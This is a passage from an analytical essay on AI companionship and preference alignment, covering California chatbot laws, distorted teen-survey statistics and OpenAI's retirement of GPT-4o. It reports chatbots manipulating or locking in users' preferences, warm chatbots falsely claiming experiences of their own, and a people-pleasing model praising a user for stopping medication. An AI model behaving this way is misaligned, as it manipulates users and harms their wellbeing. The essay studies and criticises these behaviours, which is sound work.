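| The person's at the start | The system resists later changes of mind |
| The person's at the end | Any manipulation is fine if the person ends up approving of it |
| What the person would have thought without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping someone to develop better values |
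| Every version of the person | The system may have to do nothing |

Under the last option, which is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, a system may influence people only if every version of them, before and after the influence, would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no system at all. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. An AI romance would fail it if the person would have been appalled beforehand, even if they were delighted afterwards.

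Carroll and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the numbers alone that we should side with the earlier Bob, however obvious that may seem. If the example were instead about a teenager who hates classical music at first and later loves it, every number could stay the same, but most people would side with the later self. AI romance is controversial partly because some people see it as more like the conspiracy theories and others as more like the music.

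A developer would not solve the problem by repeating the survey every year and retraining its chatbot on the answers. As Carroll and colleagues note, someone whose preferences a system has already locked in will express them again. The developer could then sincerely report that the public still wants the product.

### Standards for assistants and limits on influence

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. They argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. We judge a teacher by whether students learn. Students' ratings are useful evidence of that, but a teacher who aimed only for high ratings would be a bad one. Ratings of chatbots could likewise be used as evidence of how well the chatbots meet their standards,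 but not as their only aim.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what someone wants and helps them make difficult choices without deciding for them. It also recognises that a person's values can matter more than an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them.

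This standard handles some cases well. A good assistant wouldn't pretend to be in love with a user to keep them talking, however highly the user rated the conversation. The standard's implications for companion apps are less clear, because people disagree about whether "AI partner" is a legitimate role. Tan and colleagues also rely on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable ways of changing someone's values, which they accept nobody has drawn precisely. They are right that people's preferences can adapt to bad circumstances, as when someone stops wanting friends after years without any, but critics could say this about almost any preference they dislike.

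Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to set limits on influence directly. They start from the idea that people have several layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of who they are, and lasting values. Someone might want comfort from a chatbot tonight, hope to start dating next year, and see themselves as a person who makes time for friends. A chatbot that provided that comfort every evening could undermine the other two preferences.

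Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue a person's wellbeing only within limits. It should not set the layers against each other, leave people regretting the outcome or worsen their factual mistakes. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. It should also stay within an influence budget:

Σ *d*(preferences with the system, preferences without it) ≤ *B*

Here *d* measures how far apart the two sets of preferences are at each step, and *B* is the limit on total influence. A second limit restricts how far apart they can be at any one step.

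The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how this might work and how much it leaves open. Imagine a simpler rule that allows a chatbot to shift people's intention to seek AI companionship by at most five points in a month. The warm versions, with a shift of 5.8, would break this rule but pass if the limit were ten, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either limit. The result also depends on the comparison. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and the shift might be smaller compared with an ordinary chatbot. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit and the comparison as normative choices. They add that "no intervention" is an unsuitable comparison when someone's life is already going badly, for example because of an addiction.

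Their rule about factual mistakes may be the easiest to apply. The warm chatbots falsely claimed to have had experiences of their own, and a developer can remove such claims without deciding whether AI romance is good for people.

### Is it paternalistic to resist what users want?

A defender of AI companions could object to all of these proposals. Adults choose their own friends, hobbies and partners, often badly, and we normally let them. If a user wants an affectionate chatbot and the developer withholds it for the user's own good, the developer is being paternalistic. Appealing to what the user would want after reflection is no better if the developer decides what that is.

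Users' own accounts give the objection some weight. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with young adults in relationships with AI, most of whom thought the relationship had been good for them. One said her AI partner's encouragement had helped her take her medication regularly. Such accounts can't show how people would have fared without an AI partner, and some are ambiguous. Another participant credited his companion with helping him stop taking medication and leave therapy, which could have been a recovery or a serious mistake. Still, a critic who has never had an AI partner should hesitate to tell these people they are wrong about their own lives.

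One response is that users' consent doesn't count for much. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes rules for human-like AI, argues that a warm system can apply pressure that feels like care, so users mistake its influence for their own decision. Over time, it can also take over things they used to do themselves. Both cases look like consent from the outside, so the paper concludes that apparent consent is no evidence of autonomy.

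A user's apparent consent is probably weaker evidence of a real choice when a company has designed the influence on them, hidden it and profited from it, but it still counts. Human friends also influence us through warmth, and we don't conclude that nobody really chooses their friends. If apparent consent were no evidence at all, a user could never show that a critic was mistaken. Other facts matter too, such as whether the user is becoming isolated.

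A better response is that developers influence users whatever they do. Every chatbot has some level of warmth, and someone has to set it. In the trial, moving from a cold version to a warm one changed what people wanted a month later. A company that picks a warm setting because it scores well in first conversations is therefore influencing users too, and can't claim that only its critics are interfering. Both settings need a justification, and this argument doesn't prove that the colder one is right.

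The objection also relies on a person having a single set of wishes to respect. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant must either ignore the limit she set for herself or overrule what she wants now. A companion app would face the same choice if a user asked it to stop after an hour and then wanted to continue. Letting people set such limits, with a short delay before they can remove them, seems a reasonable compromise because the restriction comes from the user.

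How a developer resists a preference also matters. It could give users information, stop cultivating the preference, refuse a request or secretly steer users towards something else. Telling someone about the trial's results respects their choice, and the paternalism objection has little force against it. Secretly making a chatbot colder to wean people off it would be manipulation, even with good intentions. It might also hurt them, since 15.8% of participants who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

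Several recent proposals take a middle position. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) recommends that chatbots act as fiduciaries, like a lawyer or doctor who must put the client's interests first. A company could still try to keep users engaged, but only when that served the users' interests. The paper describes a fiduciary as an adviser and not a moral authority, so a chatbot could question someone's plan to spend every evening with it and then accept their decision. *Position* (2026), which wants developers to train models for users' long-term wellbeing, warns that heavy-handed advice can make people resist it.

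It is still unclear who should define wellbeing. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, lists individuals, communities, companies and democratic institutions as candidates but doesn't choose between them. For an adult's private relationship with a chatbot, the individual has the strongest claim to define it, if they know what the product is designed to do. Most of CIP's respondents would give children less freedom, as societies do with gambling and alcohol.

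The objection is therefore strongest when an adult has deliberately chosen a companion app and somebody wants to take it away or secretly change it. It is much weaker for general-purpose chatbots. In the British survey, most people who turned to AI for company or support had used one of these. Someone who opens a general-purpose chatbot to fix a spreadsheet hasn't asked it to befriend them. A developer who makes it less warm by default doesn't override anyone's choice, as long as users can turn the warmth back up.

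## How companies, lawmakers and campaigners use the figures

Legitimising AI companionship is only one way to use a figure about it. A campaigner might cite the figure to show how many people a product could harm, and a company might treat it as a measure of demand. We can check some of these uses because legislatures publish the arguments for their bills and companies sometimes explain their decisions.

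### Teenagers and a California law

In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families and campaigns on children's safety, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. Its 16 July press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), reported that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. The full report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), adds that 46% saw companions mainly as tools or programs.

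In the press release, Common Sense called the use of companions "mainstream teen behavior", which sounds like normalization. But it also called the products unsuitable for minors and backed a ban, so it was reporting that the behaviour is common without endorsing it.

Three months later, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced that he had signed SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025) sets out the law's requirements. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and they must tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. For users they know to be minors, they must also give a reminder every three hours and take steps against sexually explicit content.

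The dates suggest that the survey did not lead to the law. Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed the bill on 3 February, the day Senator Steve Padilla introduced it. By the time the survey came out, the state Senate had passed the bill by 28 votes to 5 and two Assembly committees had approved it.

The survey is also missing from the legislature's main arguments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), written for a hearing on 8 July, relies mostly on cases of people who harmed or killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Its few statistics measure demand for chatbots. It reports that Character.AI had over 20 million users, and that about 12% of companion users in an MIT study had turned to chatbots because of loneliness. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) quotes a letter from Common Sense about addictive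 design, with no percentages.

The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the version amended in September, repeats the MIT figures but doesn't mention the survey, although legislators had two more months to add it. The final Senate analysis mentions only "millions of consumers" who use chatbots as friends, mentors or romantic partners, then discusses the dangers.

Government Technology's *California Lawmakers Worry AI Chatbots Harming Teens*, a republished newspaper report, gives the 72% figure and calls teenage use "a driving force" for Padilla. But the Padilla remark it quotes dates from April and is about the danger of conversations going wrong. Padilla or other legislators may have discussed the survey privately, which the bill analyses would not show.

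The law's main requirements don't depend on the figure. A chatbot should respond properly to a suicidal teenager whether 72% of teenagers use AI companions or 2% do. The percentage matters more for how urgently the legislature should act.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The survey had a clearer role in the campaign for AB 1064, a stricter California bill that Common Sense sponsored. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. The bill's fact sheet, *LEAD for Kids Act*, links to the survey. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, a page from the Assembly member who wrote the bill, recommends Common Sense's report on companions.

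When a Senate committee approved the bill, Common Sense Media said in a statement that "3 in 4 teens are using social AI companions" and that the law needed to catch up. It used the figure as evidence of how many teenagers were at risk. The formal case for the bill was again about harm, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1064* (2025) contains no survey percentages.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he argued that the state can't prepare young people for a future in which AI is "ubiquitous" by stopping them from using it. This argument comes closer to legitimation than anything in the SB 243 analyses, because he gave the expected spread of a technology as a reason to allow it. But he relied on a forecast about AI in general, not a survey finding about companions, and he called the interactions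 the bill targeted "abhorrent".

The ubiquity of AI would also be a weak argument for letting children use AI companions. Cars are ubiquitous too, and we don't prepare twelve-year-olds for them by letting them drive. The argument is stronger for ordinary AI tools, which Newsom feared the bill would also cover.

An industry group made a similar argument based on how AI is already used. Government Technology reports that Aodhan Downey of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told a Senate hearing that AI helps with tutoring, children's health care and young people in crisis. Downey used these examples to argue for keeping AI available to minors. The quoted remarks include no figures and don't defend AI romance.

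In 2026 Padilla proposed further rules for children. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) states that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11% do so daily, citing a report by Minnesota's attorney general. It then lists benefits, including emotional support without judgement, before a much longer account of harms. It therefore uses the figures to show the scale of the practice and bases the argument for regulating it on the harms.

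### How a figure changes as people repeat it

The survey's results became less accurate as campaigners and politicians repeated them. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025) records the launch of the GUARD Act, a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy both quoted figures without naming a source. The table compares their statements, and the one from Common Sense, with the closest results in the 2025 survey.

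| Speaker | Statement | Closest survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | "3 in 4 teens are using" AI companions | 72% had used one at least once, and 52% used them at least a few times a month |
| Josh Hawley | "More than seventy percent of American children are now using these AI products" | The same 72%, which covers only ages 13 to 17 |
| Chris Murphy | "Nearly 70 percent of teenagers" use chatbots "as a substitute for friendship" | 33% had used companions for social interaction or relationships |

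Hawley may have meant chatbots in general, and the figure could be about right for those. Murphy's statement is harder to defend because it more than doubles the 33%, which also includes role-playing and conversation practice, and because the survey found that 80% of teenagers prioritise their real friends.

These senators exaggerated the figure to help restrict AI companions. But if teenagers respond to news about their peers as the visitors to Petrified Forest did, hearing that most teenagers have replaced friends with chatbots could normalize the practice more than hearing the correct figure would. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously in April 2026. Bereaved parents were watching, and the statistics may have made little difference to the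 vote.

Journalists also selected and altered results. Connecticut Public (2025) wrote that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had used AI for activities such as seeking advice, flirting and having deep conversations, but the 72% figure covers any use of an AI companion. CBS News emphasised the 31% who found talking to AI companions at least as satisfying as talking to friends. TechSpot headlined its article *AI is the new best friend for many teens*, and also reported Common Sense's advice that under-18s should avoid companions. An editor could equally have led with the 46% who see companions mainly as tools.

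Writers face a similar choice when reporting Gallup's study of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reports the "good news" that about 93% had a strong in-person friendship and the "weird news" that 33% "said they had an AI companion". Gault later writes that 33% had used AI "as a companion". Someone who chatted with ChatGPT on one dull evening might fit only the second description.

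Gault also includes Gallup's caution that, although people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, the researchers couldn't tell whether the loneliness came first. Without that caution, a story that cited the 33% figure and the loneliness result could easily suggest that AI companions had made a third of young people lonely.

Common Sense published two more surveys in 2026, and they show how much the results depend on the question. In June, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 use AI, and that over a third of those users had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. In October, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from Common Sense's Youth AI Safety Institute, reported that 65% had ever used AI in their free time. The lower figure probably reflects the exclusion of schoolwork. The headline of NPR's *Nearly 2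 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) again replaces "have ever used" with "use".

In the October survey, only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". A high rate of use is therefore a poor measure of how much users like AI, and an even worse measure of whether they approve of it.

### Why OpenAI brought back GPT-4o

Companies can learn what users want without a public survey. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. Users protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

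OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had acted on "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", its paying customers. These users had asked for more time to move uses such as creative ideation to other models, and said they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI used these preferences both to measure demand and to justify its decision. But they came from customers who complained, who may have been very different from the average user.

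OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that newer models had the necessary improvements and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage may understate demand. OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers, while the 0.1% appears to be a share of all users. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. And 0.1% of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in mid-2025 would be 700,000 people. The figure also doesn't measure how strongly users felt about the model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate it.

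OpenAI's two decisions are consistent if it only meant to give users more time. But neither the complaints nor the 0.1% could show whether attachment to GPT-4o was good for people. California's legislators had used the same model as evidence of harm. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 243 describes a user who told GPT-4o about stopping medication and was told, "I am so proud of you."

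User feedback continues to affect how ChatGPT talks. OpenAI writes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. This is evidence that developers respond to what users like, which is one half of the amplification loop. It doesn't show that the feedback made the model warmer or that surveys such as CIP's influenced it.

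### Public attitudes as a reason for limits

Attitude surveys can also support restrictions. *The Moral Threshold of AI Companionship and Desired Governance* (McStay and Bakir, 2025) reports a survey of 2,073 British adults, chosen to match the population. Respondents saw possible benefits in education, entertainment and reducing loneliness. They also worried about emotional dependency, deception and children, and most wanted regulation.

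McStay and Bakir also found limits to people's acceptance of human-like design, particularly where users might be unsure whether an AI has agency or emotional depth. They call this a moral threshold. For example, someone might accept a chatbot with a name and a sense of humour but object if it pleaded not to be left alone.

The British survey is better evidence for a policy than CIP's 17% because it asked about governance as well as the practice. Using it to justify a policy still requires the premise that public attitudes should inform policy. Critics who accept that premise when the public favours limits can't reject it just because another survey finds the public more permissive. It is unclear whether the British survey has influenced any law.

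SB 1119 would require operators to prevent chatbots from claiming to children to be sentient, conscious or human. A poll could support the rule by showing how many children would believe such a claim. The committee's analysis instead quotes the Minnesota attorney general's view that human-like design can confuse "even trained engineers".

It is harder to trace whether polls have influenced arguments for AI welfare or bills to deny AI legal personhood. They would be weak evidence in either case. The AIMS results can't show whether an AI can suffer, and legal personhood doesn't depend on consciousness, since companies are legal persons and aren't thought to have feelings. Legislators could still use a poll to judge how controversial their decision would be.

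### Who pays for the research

Some funders of Common Sense Media's newer research make AI products that it tests, as its Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges. The institute published the June survey, and its industry funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, according to Common Sense Media. CNN reports that the institute has a starting budget of $20 million a year and that Common Sense says funders have no say in the research.

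Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* notes that Common Sense has rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk". Companies trying to buy praise would probably want better ratings, although Common Sense may have issued these before it took the money.

Common Sense has also campaigned with OpenAI. In January 2026, it announced a joint California ballot measure that would have required protections for children against emotional manipulation and simulated romance (Common Sense Media, 2026). According to the SB 1119 analysis, the two dropped the measure after child-safety groups and others criticised it and the way they had proposed it. The partnership is a good reason to publish the full questionnaires and data, though it doesn't make the survey figures wrong.

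Anthropic had a more direct role in *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a Stanford report on the lessons of a November 2025 workshop that Anthropic co-organised. Linthicum and one of the six co-authors work for Anthropic. The workshop's participants came from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI, Common Sense, universities and other research organisations.

The Stanford report describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", so the risks of companionship can also arise with general-purpose chatbots such as Claude. TechNet, an industry group, had opposed SB 243 partly because the bill covered general-purpose chatbots. The report supports the legislators on this point, so its conclusion doesn't look designed to protect Anthropic.

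Other conclusions suit companies better. Linthicum and colleagues treat the overall effect of AI companions as an open question and call for closer partnerships between companies and universities. Both positions are reasonable, because the evidence is mixed and companies hold data that researchers need. But a company that supplies data can influence which questions researchers can answer, even if it doesn't change the report itself.

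### The cost of not asking

Companies would still have such figures if researchers stopped publishing them, which is the best reply to people who oppose publication. OpenAI knew how many people chose GPT-4o each day, while the public had only the percentage that OpenAI decided to release. Legislators also depend on data from companies. The SB 1119 analysis uses OpenAI's data for its estimate that about 560,000 weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania. The companies' own usage studies are valuable, but outsiders can't easily check them.

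Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, argue that surveys help monitor its effects on people and give those people a voice in how companies and governments manage AI. Surveys can also reach people who don't use AI and cover parts of life that company records may miss. ChatGPT's logs may show that someone talks to it every night, but not whether that person has close friends, which Gallup asked about directly.

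A lack of figures can also help opponents defeat regulation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed SB 243 partly because it wasn't clear that addiction to chatbots was "of such a magnitude as to warrant government intervention". Nobody can answer that objection without measuring the problem. SB 243 will provide a little more public data from July 2027, when operators must start reporting how often they refer users to crisis services.

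This reply justifies collecting and publishing figures, but not every way of presenting them. A company seeking investors could quote "mainstream teen behavior" as a sign of demand. Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) makes this harder by stating alongside its findings that AI companionship isn't safe for anyone under 18. But a company can leave that statement out, and if the presentation to investors is private, the public may never find out.
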